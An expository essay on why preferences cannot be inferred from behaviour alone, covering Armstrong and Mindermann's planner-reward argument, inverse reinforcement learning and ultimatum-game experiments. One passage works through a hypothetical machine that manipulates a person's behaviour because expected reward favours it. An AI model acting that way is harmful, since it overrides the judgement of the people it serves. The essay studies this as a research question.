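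This planner sounds contrived, but it is one of several that fit the same behaviour. The table shows how different pairs of planner and reward can explain a person who always picks cake over fruit. The first three rows are Armstrong and Mindermann's "degenerate" pairs, and the last is closer to what an acquaintance might suggest.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What a host should serve her |
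|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: picks cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Greedy: picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-greedy: picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Fruit |
| Tempted: adds 0.5 to the reward of anything sweet, then picks the highest total | 0.2 | 0.6 | Fruit |

All four pairs produce cake. The greedy pair works for any policy, because the observer can always give a reward of 1 to whatever the person did and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy pair reverses both parts of the greedy one. In general, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would have done with −R. Then

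(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R),

so the two minus signs cancel, as the translations do in Anderson's argument about mental images.

New environments do not help here as they did with the mouse. Suppose the person picks fruit when the cake is in another room. This rules out a planner that picks cake everywhere, but an indifferent planner can still return her whole policy, including this choice. The mirror image of any pair also makes the same choices in every room, so if the tempted pair predicts her behaviour everywhere, its mirror image does too.

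A Bayesian runs into the same difficulty. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over planners. The observer cannot calculate it without a prior over planners, P(p). If he thinks that, for each reward function, her planner is equally likely to produce cake or fruit, then her choice of cake has probability one half under every reward function, and seeing it changes nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Here, nothing about what would be good for her follows from what she does, unless the observer adds an assumption about how the two are related.

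### The worst case

A host who cannot tell which reward function is right might still hope for a menu that is never very bad. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound to show how little he can guarantee. The *regret* of a policy for a reward function, Reg(π, R), is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of this one. For every policy π,

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R),

where the maximum on the left is over all reward functions and the one on the right is over all policies π′ as well. However the host acts, some reward function makes his choice at least half as bad as the worst mistake anyone could have made.

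Let R be the reward function that allows the worst mistake, and let M be the gap between the highest and lowest values that any policy can reach under R. If R is the true reward, the host's regret is the distance between his policy's value and the highest value. If the true reward is −R, the ranking of policies reverses, and his regret is the distance between his policy's value under R and the lowest value. The two distances add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

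Suppose a host serves either cake or fruit once, and the reward for each is between −1 and 1. Choosing the wrong one lowers the reward by at most 2. A host who always serves cake could lose the full 2, while one who tosses a coin loses at most 1 on average, and no other rule has a lower maximum average loss.

The bound concerns guarantees, so it matters less to a host who has some idea of how people behave. If he is 99% sure that she likes cake at least as much as fruit, his expected regret from serving cake is at most 0.02, though he could not have become that sure from watching her choose.

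Armstrong and Mindermann credit the bound to Tom Everitt and colleagues, who had already proved it for agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) thought that adapting it to their setting took little work, and urged them to emphasise simplicity.

### Whether simplicity helps

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by one of the two authors, gives an example from physics. In its alternative to general relativity, invisible angels push every particle exactly as relativity predicts. No observation can favour relativity over the angels, but relativity is simpler, and either theory will do for making predictions. Two explanations of a person's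 behaviour can also make identical predictions, but a machine serving the person's reward might do opposite things depending on which explanation it used. An observer of behaviour therefore needs Occam's razor to pick the right explanation, even though a physicist can make the same predictions without it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. A simplicity prior halves a candidate's probability for each extra bit of length.

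They argue that no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, because a program that produces p and R needs only one more short instruction, "apply p to R", to produce π. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, so they are among the simplest that fit. A programmer who has π can build each of them in a line or two. For the indifferent pair, the programmer writes "return π whatever the reward" and adds a reward function that is zero everywhere.

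A reasonable pair must also specify which of the person's choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Suppose the policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, the indifferent pair 10,050 and a reasonable pair 10,500. Under the simplicity prior, the indifferent pair is then more than 10¹³⁵ times as probable as the reasonable one.

These numbers are invented. The least certain part of the argument is the extra length of the reasonable pair, which Armstrong and Mindermann state as a conjecture. Part of their evidence is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. This alone does not prove the conjecture, because the policy already includes what the person would pay after seeing each number, though not which of those prices reflects her real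 valuation.

Their better evidence is that people disagree about such judgements. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the policy alone settled which choices are mistakes, this much disagreement would be surprising. A hundred independent yes-or-no judgements would add about a hundred bits to an explanation that included them, more than enough for it to lose to a simpler one under a simplicity prior.

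The shortest program for a person's behaviour may represent what she wants and then simulate how she thinks. A reasonable pair might then be as short as the policy, which would undermine the conjecture. But the degenerate pairs would still be within a few lines of the minimum, so simplicity would not clearly favour the reasonable pair.

The choice of programming language is a more serious weakness, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge it. Program length depends on the language, and somebody could design one in which the single symbol "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. They restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum add at most a constant c to the program's length. This seems fair, because somebody designing a language to favour the right pair would already have to know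 which pair is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a pair and its mirror image have comparable complexity, meaning that their lengths differ by at most the constant c. But if c is 20 bits, a simplicity prior could still favour one of them by a million to one. Their claim that complexity doesn't distinguish a reward function from its negative therefore holds only up to this constant, although the proof doesn't show that the prior would favour the right one. The NeurIPS reviewer made a related complaint, that the submitted version put no upper limit on its constants, but found Armstrong and Mindermann's defence of the conjecture convincing and raised the paper's score.

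Other measures of simplicity also fail to exclude every degenerate pair. If slow programs also count as complex, the indifferent pair still counts as simple, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone leaves the greedy pair, and limiting that of the reward function alone leaves the indifferent one. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs but allows a new one, which treats the person as indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest. This pair meets the requirement because it can divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

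### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add *normative assumptions*, assumptions about the reward function or the planner that he cannot deduce from observed behaviour. They are normative because they involve judging what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake.

The observer might assume that the person who picks cake cares what she eats, which excludes the indifferent pair, and that people do not systematically choose what they like least, which excludes the anti-greedy pair. The greedy and tempted pairs remain. If she says the next morning that she wishes she had eaten the fruit, he can choose the tempted pair, provided he also assumes that her regrets are a better guide to what she wants than her appetite was. That assumption could be wrong, because she may only be saying what she thinks her doctor would like to hear.

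Small changes in what counts as a mistake can lead to very different conclusions about what a person wants. In a comment on the follow-up post, a reader considers someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. An observer might decide that she doesn't really want the coffee and drinks it only because she can't wake up without it. He could similarly decide that she really wants heroin, because she would seek it out after trying it, and that avoiding it is her mistake. Both theories can be consistent with all of her behaviour.

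The same choice determines what counts as manipulation. A person who buys a product after seeing an advertisement may be rational and value the product, or the advertisement may have overridden her judgement without changing her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that maximises its estimate of her reward may gain by deliberately overriding her judgement.

Suppose the machine assigns a 99% probability to a person's real reward function, and following that function would yield a reward of 10. The machine could instead change her behaviour so that she pursues a goal that is very easy to satisfy. It assigns a 1% probability to this being her real goal, in which case the change would yield 1,000. Otherwise, the change would still yield 9 under her real reward function. The expected reward from changing her behaviour is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 9 = 18.91, which is more than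 10, so the machine changes it.

People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that humans share normative assumptions, and they suggest looking for the smallest sufficient set. One place to look is in how the agent works internally. In their example, a poker player has a full house that loses only if her opponent holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting confidently, and she calls instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

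The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and both lead her to call. If she were a computer program, an observer could read the code and see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from her opponent's manner. But the observer would have to trust that a variable named "probability of winning" means what its name suggests, and a human brain has no named variables. Watching her play when she knows her opponent's cards would also seem to distinguish the two reward functions, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people who draw conclusions this way already rely on many normative assumptions.

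### Nine days of procrastination

An assumption can narrow the possible answers to one that is false. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that this danger is central to the subject because inferring a reward from a policy always requires an assumption about how the two are related, and that assumption may be wrong. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper.

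Doing the work is worth −1 to her, and she later receives a reward worth R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. She does the work on the last possible day, whereas a fully rational person would do it on the first day if R is clearly above 1 and never if R is below 1.

*Hyperbolic discounting* can explain her behaviour. A hyperbolic discounter divides a cost or reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience. Suppose k is 1, R is 2.5 and the reward arrives the day after the work. Doing the work today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Doing it tomorrow is worth more, −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33, so she waits. The next day she makes the same comparison and waits again. On the last day she can't put it off, and since 0.25 is better than nothing, she writes the paper.

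Steinhardt and Evans analysed such a record with two model classes. One contains only people who choose optimally apart from random noise of unknown size. After six days of waiting, an observer who uses this class is very confident that R is below 1, meaning that the person doesn't care about the task. An assistant that acted on this estimate might cancel the paper. When she finishes on the last day, the estimate of R returns to about where it started, because this class can explain the whole record only by assuming a lot of noise, and very noisy choices reveal almost nothing about R.

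The other class also contains hyperbolic discounters, and an observer who uses it never becomes confident that she doesn't care. Steinhardt and Evans add that the gap between the two analyses would be larger if she had more time before the deadline.

The observer was wrong on the sixth day because his class of candidate explanations was misspecified and left out the kind of person he was watching, not because several candidates predicted the same behaviour.

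Testing predictions may not reveal a misspecified class either. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts her behaviour on 99% of the days. The correct theory, that she is working towards the goal, could score below 99% if it gets a few details of her plan wrong. A researcher who chose between them by accuracy would then pick the wrong one, and would expect her to continue the boring task even if she could take a shortcut to the goal.

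### Wider classes and more explanations

One response is to model more kinds of bias. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a class of models in which preferences, beliefs, noise and hyperbolic discounting can all vary, and inferred them together from short walks through a simulated neighbourhood.

One walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop just before she gets there. A model class that includes time-inconsistent planning offers a natural explanation. She preferred the cafe when she set out, but the donuts became more tempting when she could have them at once. Her preference for the cafe must be strong enough to start her towards it but too weak to get her past the donuts. Very noisy choices could also explain the walk.

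Another walker takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut shop, perhaps because she foresaw the temptation. But if there is a noodle shop that has closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure, and then her route shows little about how she feels about donuts. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a few actions often fail to identify a single set of preferences when a person may have false beliefs and biases.

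Another analysis covers three walks by one person, who ends up at a donut shop twice and at a cafe once. Models without time inconsistency imply that she prefers donuts and visited the cafe by chance. The wider class of models, which allows time inconsistency, weakly favours the opposite conclusion, with a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe.

To see whether such inferences are sensible, Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate explanations of the first two walks. The participants had seen two earlier walks that suggested the walker preferred the cafe, and they knew she had accurate information. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for one walk and avoiding temptation as the best for the other. This supports Armstrong and Mindermann's view that people share assumptions about planners. It doesn't show that the assumptions are true, since the walkers were simulated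 and nobody could ask them their reasons.

An observer who widens the class is therefore less likely to leave out the truth, but more likely to include several explanations that his data cannot separate. Better data can sometimes separate them. The procrastinator who discounts hyperbolically would finish the task at once if she had only one day to do it, because 0.25 is better than nothing. Someone with R below 1 would still not do it, apart from random slips. A one-day deadline therefore separates these two people, as the fork in the maze separated mice with different values for water.

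If a model class allows every planner, better data does not help, because every reward function fits any policy. Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker who would continue to smoke even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of hypothetical situations. Most people would still hesitate to say that he values it, because of what they know about addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans argue that standard methods would not reach the same conclusion even with unlimited data. They mention proposals to rely on the choices people make after careful reflection, which is itself a normative assumption, and say that it is still difficult to turn such ideas into safe and practical algorithms.

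Researchers have since looked for classes between these extremes. Armstrong and Mindermann thought well of an anonymous 2019 conference submission in which a flexible planner starts out noisily rational, then adapts to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. This method assumes that people are not too far from rational, but does not require the researcher to list people's biases in advance.

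*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes instead that people make mistakes because attention takes effort. A customer may choose the wrong phone contract because reading them all is not worth the effort, even though she knows exactly what she wants. The analyst observes how an agent acts in several environments and checks whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. If there is no solution, the agent's behaviour contradicts the assumption. If there are solutions, they give a set of possible utilities and possible amounts of effort that attention requires, so the agent is only partially identified.

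*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what is best for them. It assumes only that the person is a *no-regret learner*, whose average loss compared with the best fixed way of acting shrinks towards zero over time. In general, an observer can learn only which action she prefers in each state. If she tries cake, fruit and cheese for a while and settles on cake, the observer can tell that cake is best for her, but not by how much, or whether she prefers fruit to cheese.

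The observer can infer more if he makes a stronger assumption, such as that she picks each option in proportion to e raised to the power of its reward, a common form of noisy rationality. If she picks cake 88% of the time and fruit 12%, the difference in reward is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves limits on the error of such estimates, which depend on how often she visits each state. But if she ate fruit only on the days when the cafe had sold out of cake, and the observer didn't know this, his estimate would depend only on how often the cafe ran out and wouldn't measure how much she likes fruit.

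## Models of other players in bargaining and games, 1982 to 2021

Unlike the cake eater, people who bargain have reason to care what an observer concludes about them, because what one side believes about the other affects what it offers. They gain by seeming unwilling to give in, whether or not they are. An observer then has to infer their beliefs and preferences from behaviour that may be meant to influence him.

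### Refused offers

Much of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, which Manski used to show how little we can infer about a proposer from an offer. The responder can accept the offer or leave both players with nothing. She seems easier to understand because she knows exactly what each answer will pay. If she wanted only money, she would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest amount allowed.

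In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) reported that people don't play this way. Their participants divided 4 or 10 German marks. Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, give an average offer of 37% in 21 games, with seven proposers offering half. A week later, experienced players offered 32% on average and only two offered half, but responders refused five of the 21 offers.

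Many later experiments found the same. Capraro and Rodriguez Lara (2025) report that the lowest share responders will accept is typically more than 25%. According to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*, responders often refuse offers below 40%, but refuse much less often if they think a computer made the offer.

People don't seem to refuse offers because the sums are small. In a 1995 study in Indonesia, the largest pot was about 100 dollars, at a time when yearly output per person was 670 dollars, and Falk reports that refusals did not depend on the size of the pot. Refusal rates do differ between societies. The Tsimané of Bolivia refused none of 70 offers, while the Hadza of Tanzania refused 13 of 55. The Hadza may dislike unfair offers more, or a Hadza who accepts one may have more to lose among her neighbours, and the refusal rates fit both explanations.

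### Two reasons to refuse

Clifton builds a small model of these two explanations. A responder may dislike unfair treatment enough to give up money over it, even if nobody will ever know. Or she may expect to meet this proposer or an onlooker again, and refuse a low offer now so that they offer her more later.

Let s be the share she is offered, and count any offer below 0.4 as unfair. F is how much she dislikes accepting an unfair offer, and I is how much she expects to gain in future from refusing one. For an unfair offer,

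utility of accepting = s − F

utility of refusing = I,

so she accepts only if s is greater than F + I. If the offer is 0.4 or more, accepting is worth s and refusing is worth nothing, so she accepts.

Clifton compares two candidates, written (F, I). Under the *fairness candidate*, (0.15, 0.05), the responder refuses mainly because she dislikes unfairness. Under the *reputation candidate*, (0.05, 0.15), she refuses mainly to influence later offers. Both have F + I = 0.20, so they predict the same response to every offer. For example, both predict that she will refuse 0.18 and accept 0.22. A proposer who watches her play a thousand games therefore ends with the same odds between the two candidates as he began with.

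This doesn't harm him if he then plays her under the same conditions. He offers just over 0.20, she accepts, and he keeps almost 0.80 whichever candidate is true.

Now suppose both players know they will never meet again and nobody else will hear what happened. Refusing can no longer earn her anything later, so only F matters. She will accept anything above 0.15 under the fairness candidate and anything above 0.05 under the reputation candidate. The proposer's two sensible offers are just above these thresholds, and the table shows what he keeps from each, ignoring the tiny excess.

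| Offer | If the fairness candidate is true | If the reputation candidate is true | Expected, at 50% on the reputation candidate | Expected, at 90% on the reputation candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.855 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If he assigns probability π to the reputation candidate, he expects 0.95π of the pot from the low offer and 0.85 from the higher one. He therefore makes the low offer when π is greater than 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. At 90%, he expects only 0.005 more of the pot from the low offer than from the higher one. If the fairness candidate is true, she refuses the low offer and he gets nothing instead of 0.85.

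Clifton admits to tilting the example towards a bad outcome by giving the false explanation a prior of 90%. Such priors are not unusual, though, and people often tolerate them because they expect the data to correct the error. In this example, the proposer would make the same losing offer no matter how many games were observed.

He could have told the two candidates apart by watching her respond to an offer of 0.10 in a single game that she knew to be one-shot. She would refuse the offer under the fairness candidate and accept it under the reputation candidate. Any one-shot offer between 0.05 and 0.15 separates the two, including one he makes himself, but testing her with his own offer could cost him the whole pot.

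### Experiments that take away a reason

Experimenters have looked for such games and found that F and I are not the only possible reasons for refusing. Even "dislike of unfairness" covers several motives. A responder may dislike ending up with less than the proposer, which economists call *inequity aversion*. She may want to punish him for treating her badly, which they call *reciprocity*, or she may simply be angry.

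Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, kept the offer the same and changed what else the proposer could have offered. Suppose the proposer offers 2 dollars out of 10. In one game his only alternative was an equal split, and in another it was to offer nothing. A responder who cares only about how the money is divided should give the same answer in both games, but one who wants to punish greed has more reason to refuse when the proposer passed up the equal split.

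Falk and colleagues found that refusal rates for identical offers differed systematically with the other offers the proposer could have made. This rules out inequity aversion, and any other theory in which only the final amounts of money matter, as a complete explanation. They add that theories combining a concern for intentions with a concern for the distribution of money are consistent with the results. The finding also means that no single number F can describe a responder in every ultimatum game, since her dislike of an offer depends on the proposer's other options.

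However, the experiment doesn't rule out reputation as an explanation. If a proposer had nothing better to offer, refusing him would not teach him or anyone else to offer more next time. So a responder who cared only about reputation could also refuse more often when an equal split was available.

Halevy and Peters point out in *Other-Regarding Preferences* that, with suitable parameters, several theories of how people care about others fit the experimental results in a variety of settings. They therefore compare what the theories predict when the rules change slightly. In their model, where preferences are interdependent, setting a minimum offer can lead the proposer to offer less. The ordinary ultimatum game has no such minimum, so its data cannot test this prediction.

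Other experiments change what a refusal does. In the *impunity game*, a responder who refuses gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps his share. In the *private impunity game*, the proposer also never learns that she refused. The table lists the motives that could still lead a responder to refuse an unfair offer.

| Game | Refusal costs the proposer his share | Proposer learns of the refusal | Motives that remain |
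|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | Yes | Yes | Inequity aversion, reciprocity, anger, reputation |
| Ultimatum game without feedback | Yes | No | Inequity aversion, reciprocity, anger |
| Impunity game | No | Yes | Anger, reputation |
| Private impunity game | No | No | Anger |

Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, compared the ultimatum game, the impunity game and a private version of the impunity game in three studies. Responders said in advance which offers they would accept in one study, played once in another, and played a series of one-shot games in the third. About 30% to 40% of those who faced an unfair offer in the impunity game refused it, roughly half the rate in the ultimatum game. The private version had about the same refusal rate as the ordinary impunity game.

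Inequity aversion can't explain these refusals, because a responder who turns down 2 dollars while the proposer keeps 8 makes the outcome more unequal. Reciprocity can't explain them either, since the proposer loses nothing. If responders had refused in order to impress the proposer, they should have refused less often when he would never find out.

Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that anger works as a commitment device. It makes people disregard the immediate consequences and act consistently, which preserves their reputation for not accepting unfair treatment. On this account, people have the emotion because it protects their reputation, but the responder is not calculating what a particular refusal will earn her. For Clifton's proposer, this kind of refusal belongs under F, because it continues when nobody is watching. Clifton allows for this by saying that F can also represent a commitment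 to refuse unfair deals.

A later study, *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions*, objected that Yamagishi and colleagues had not guaranteed anonymity well enough. A responder who suspects that somebody will see her answer may still be protecting her reputation. When the study excluded reputational concerns, refusal rates were still significantly above zero, but they were significantly higher in public. So in Clifton's terms, both F and I seem to be positive, at least on average.

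In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) take a different view of anger. In each of their ten sessions, 14 to 18 people played 48 games with randomly changing partners. Proposers could offer 50% or 20%, and did not know whether they were playing the ultimatum or the impunity game. Unfair offers were therefore about equally common in both games, and responders had no reason to expect worse treatment in one than in the other. Proposers learned only their total points, and only after the last game, so responders could not build a reputation by refusing offers.

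Responders refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5% in the impunity game. Yet they reported more anger in the impunity game. Buskens and colleagues infer that most refusals come from a wish to punish the proposer or make the outcome more equal, and that anger alone rarely leads people to refuse.

Yamagishi and colleagues found refusal rates of 30% to 40% in the impunity game, which are hard to reconcile with the 6.5% that Buskens and colleagues found. Yamagishi's group had attributed an earlier low rate to the lack of the words "accept" and "reject" in the experiment, but Buskens's group used those words and still saw few refusals. Buskens's group suspects instead that some of Yamagishi's responders doubted whether a real person was making the offers, because two of the three studies used only unfair offers or a fixed number of them. Smaller studies have not settled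 the matter. In *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, 15 participants refused about 45% of unfair offers, while in *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes*, responders refused unfair offers more often in the ultimatum game than in the impunity game.

The disagreement matters less to Clifton's proposer than to a psychologist, because the responder will refuse in a one-shot ultimatum game whether out of anger or a wish to punish. The most useful figure for the proposer is the 33.3%, because those responders refused although they had no reputation to gain.

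A player who sees a responder reject an unfair offer should be careful about predicting anything else from the rejection. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* questions whether refusing unfair offers and returning favours come from the same preference for fairness. A responder who turns down 20% may be no more generous than anyone else when she divides the money herself.

### Models of other people's models

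Clifton argues that unidentifiability is worse in games because there is more to model. The value of I already depends on what the responder thinks other people will do, so a proposer who wants to know I has to model the responder's beliefs about them.

Suppose that I is the chance that she will later play someone who has heard of her refusal, multiplied by the amount that person would add to his offer. An I of 0.15 could come from a 50% chance of an extra 0.30 or a 75% chance of an extra 0.20. If F is 0.05, she refuses offers up to 0.20 in either case. If she then hears, and believes, that the chance is only 25%, I falls to 0.075 if she expected an extra 0.30, and to 0.05 if she expected an extra 0.20. She will now accept an offer of 0.11 only if she expected the smaller increase.

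Her expectation of that increase depends on what she thinks proposers believe about responders. Game theorists often end this regress with *level-k* models, in which a player at one level assumes that the others reason at lower levels. Clifton notes that someone who models an opponent this way has k models to consider. Additional players increase the number, because each has beliefs about all the others. If a player can be one of five types and can assign any of the same five types to each opponent, there are 25 possible descriptions of her in a two-player game and 125 in a three-player game.

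A model with many candidate descriptions can still be identifiable. An observer who saw the responder's answers to different offers in 125 different settings might be able to tell all 125 descriptions apart. In the ultimatum game, however, her answers to unfair offers reveal only one number, her threshold, and each belief or motive added to the model is another way to produce that number.

### Responders who hide their type

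The test with an offer of 0.10 assumes that the responder treats the offer as a one-shot game. The test may fail if she knows that the proposer will use her answer to choose his next offer.

Suppose they play twice, with equal pots, and nobody else is watching. He offers 0.10 in the first game to find out whether her F is 0.15 or 0.05. A responder with an F of 0.15 refuses, since accepting would be worth −0.05 to her. A responder with an F of 0.05 gains 0.05 by accepting, but then he knows her threshold, offers just over 0.05 in the second game, and leaves her with almost nothing. If a refusal convinces him that her F is 0.15, he will offer just over 0.15 instead, which is worth 0.10 to her. She therefore refuses too, because the later gain is larger than the 0.05 she gives up now.

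Game theorists call an outcome in which different types act alike a *pooling equilibrium*. If the proposer initially thought each type was 50% likely, a refusal does not change his estimate, and he makes the higher offer. Neither type then has a reason to act differently. In the raffle, an observer could tell the buyers apart by changing what he was able to see, because their answers did not depend on how he would use them.

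If her F is 0.05 and he starts out 90% sure of it, she can't always refuse. He would then learn nothing from a refusal and still make the low offer, and she would have given up 0.05 for no gain. She can't always accept either, because he would then take a refusal as proof that her F was 0.15, and she would gain by refusing. In equilibrium she refuses about 94% of the time. A refusal then lowers his probability only from 90% to 89.5%, where the two offers are worth the same to him, and he makes the higher one half of the time.

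He can still design a test that works. If the first pot is more than twice as large as the second, a responder with an F of 0.05 loses more by refusing the test offer than she could gain afterwards, so she accepts it. A refusal is then credible evidence of an F of 0.15.

Clifton discusses this under *costly signalling*, in which people accept a loss to influence what others believe about them. A responder who refuses money to look tough sends such a signal. The proposer learns something from the refusal only if responders who were merely pretending to be tough would be unwilling to give up that much money.

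### Mistakes that can explain anything

The models so far assume that the responder never makes a mistake. Real players rarely behave as consistently as game theory requires, so experimenters need to allow for mistakes. A popular way to do this is *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995.

In this theory, each player knows how often the others choose each action and works out what her own actions would pay on average. A random error with mean zero then changes how good each action looks to her, and she picks the one that looks best. The behaviour is in equilibrium if the resulting frequencies match what everybody expected. The errors may represent miscalculations or real influences on her preferences that the researcher has left out.

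Quantal response equilibrium fitted data from auctions, bargaining and many other games so well that some economists proposed making it the standard benchmark in place of Nash equilibrium, in which players make no errors. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) proved that, for any finite game in which players choose simultaneously, and any frequencies in which every action occurs at least sometimes, some distribution of errors makes those frequencies a quantal response equilibrium. This is true even if the errors for different actions must be independent, or must each have the same distribution.

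Their method is easy to follow in a game with two actions. Suppose two players each decide whether to contribute to a common fund, and withholding pays a player $1 more than contributing, whatever the other does. An experimenter sees players contribute 90% of the time. To fit this, he assumes an error that, with probability 90%, makes contributing look $1.50 better than it is and, with probability 10%, makes it look $13.50 worse. The average error is 0.9 × 1.50 − 0.1 × 13.50 = 0, as the theory requires. Ninety per cent of the time, contributing looks 50 cents better than withholding, so the player contributes.

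If players had contributed only 10% of the time, he could have assumed an error of 1.50 dollars with probability 10% and of about −0.17 dollars with probability 90%. The theory would again fit perfectly. Repeating the game ten thousand times would only tell him more exactly which frequency he had to match. (The formal definition requires errors that vary smoothly, but Haile and colleagues show that smooth errors can do the same job.)

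In more complicated games, the payoff from an action depends on how often the other players choose each of their actions. The experimenter has observed those frequencies, so he can use them to calculate the payoffs and then choose errors for each player separately.

Haile and colleagues distinguish this failure from unidentifiability. A theory is *falsifiable* if some possible data would contradict it, and in general neither falsifiability nor identifiability implies the other. Here, though, the lack of falsifiability leads to unidentifiability, because if any behaviour is possible whatever the known payoffs, observing behaviour cannot rule out any unknown payoffs. An observer who did not know how much these players valued contributing could learn nothing about it from how often they contributed, not even whether they liked or disliked contributing. The errors have the same role here as the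 planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, where a suitable planner could make any reward function fit any policy.

Haile and colleagues think this matters little for laboratory experiments, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can calculate what each action is worth. That is true if players care only about money. The responders who refused 2 dollars and got nothing evidently cared about more than money, and the experimenter doesn't know how much weight they gave to their dislike of the offer.

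### Restrictions that restore content

A researcher can make the theory testable by restricting the errors it allows. The usual choice is the *logit* form, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to λ times its average payoff. A higher λ means that players respond more strongly to payoffs. In the contribution game, the logit share of contributors is 1/(1 + e^λ), which is at most one half when λ is zero or positive. A rate of 90% therefore refutes this version, but any rate between zero and one half fits some λ. A rate of 10% gives a λ of about 2.2.

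With more actions, the logit form can be much more restrictive. Suppose that, given how the others play, three actions pay 0, 1 and 2 on average. The logit form requires their probabilities to be in the ratio 1 : x : x² for some x. If players choose the worst action 10% of the time and the middle one 20%, the ratio implies 40% for the best one. But they must choose the best one the remaining 70% of the time, so the logit form is wrong.

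How strongly a good fit supports a model depends on the game. Haile and colleagues describe a three-action game in which the logit form restricts behaviour little more than a much weaker assumption would. One action is so unattractive that players nearly always avoid it, and the logit form allows almost any split between the other two, as long as players choose the better one at least as often. Haile and colleagues recommend that researchers calculate the range of outcomes their version of the theory allows before treating a good fit as evidence.

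Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Palfrey proposed a weaker restriction in 2005, called *regular* quantal response equilibrium. It leaves the errors unspecified but requires, among other things, that players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and choose an action more often if its average payoff rises while the payoffs of the other actions stay the same. The first requirement alone excludes the contributors at 90%. That requirement holds if the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping the labels of the actions doesn't change the errors' joint distribution.

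The assumption that swapping labels makes no difference can be too strict, because one might expect larger errors for actions with larger payoffs, or similar errors for similar actions.

Another restriction, *invariance*, requires the errors to have the same distribution when the payoffs change. It allows any rate of contribution in a single game but limits how the rate can change between games. If the gain from withholding increases from 1 dollar to 2, contributions cannot rise. An experimenter who saw them rise from 90% to 95% would have to give up either invariance or the theory.

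Invariance does not always give a precise forecast. Errors of 1.50 and −13.50 dollars fit the original 90% contribution rate, but so do errors of 3 and −27 dollars with the same probabilities. When withholding pays 2 dollars more, an error of 1.50 is too small to make up the difference, so the first pair of errors predicts that nobody contributes. An error of 3 is still large enough, so the second pair predicts that 90% continue to contribute. Only the game with the larger difference can therefore distinguish the two candidates.

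It is doubtful that real errors are invariant. In one experiment on a game called the traveller's dilemma, a single error distribution could explain how behaviour changed with the payoffs. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey tested and rejected a fixed distribution in auction data, and Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong reported that a fixed distribution predicts behaviour poorly across different games.

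Haile and colleagues therefore suggest a test that removes some of a player's actions without changing the payoffs. If the errors for the remaining actions have the same distribution as before, she must choose each of those actions at least as often as she did. But the other players may react to her shorter list, which would change the expected payoffs of her actions. Haile and colleagues avoid this by using games in which one player moves first and the other responds, since the response to a given move should not depend on what else the first player could have done.

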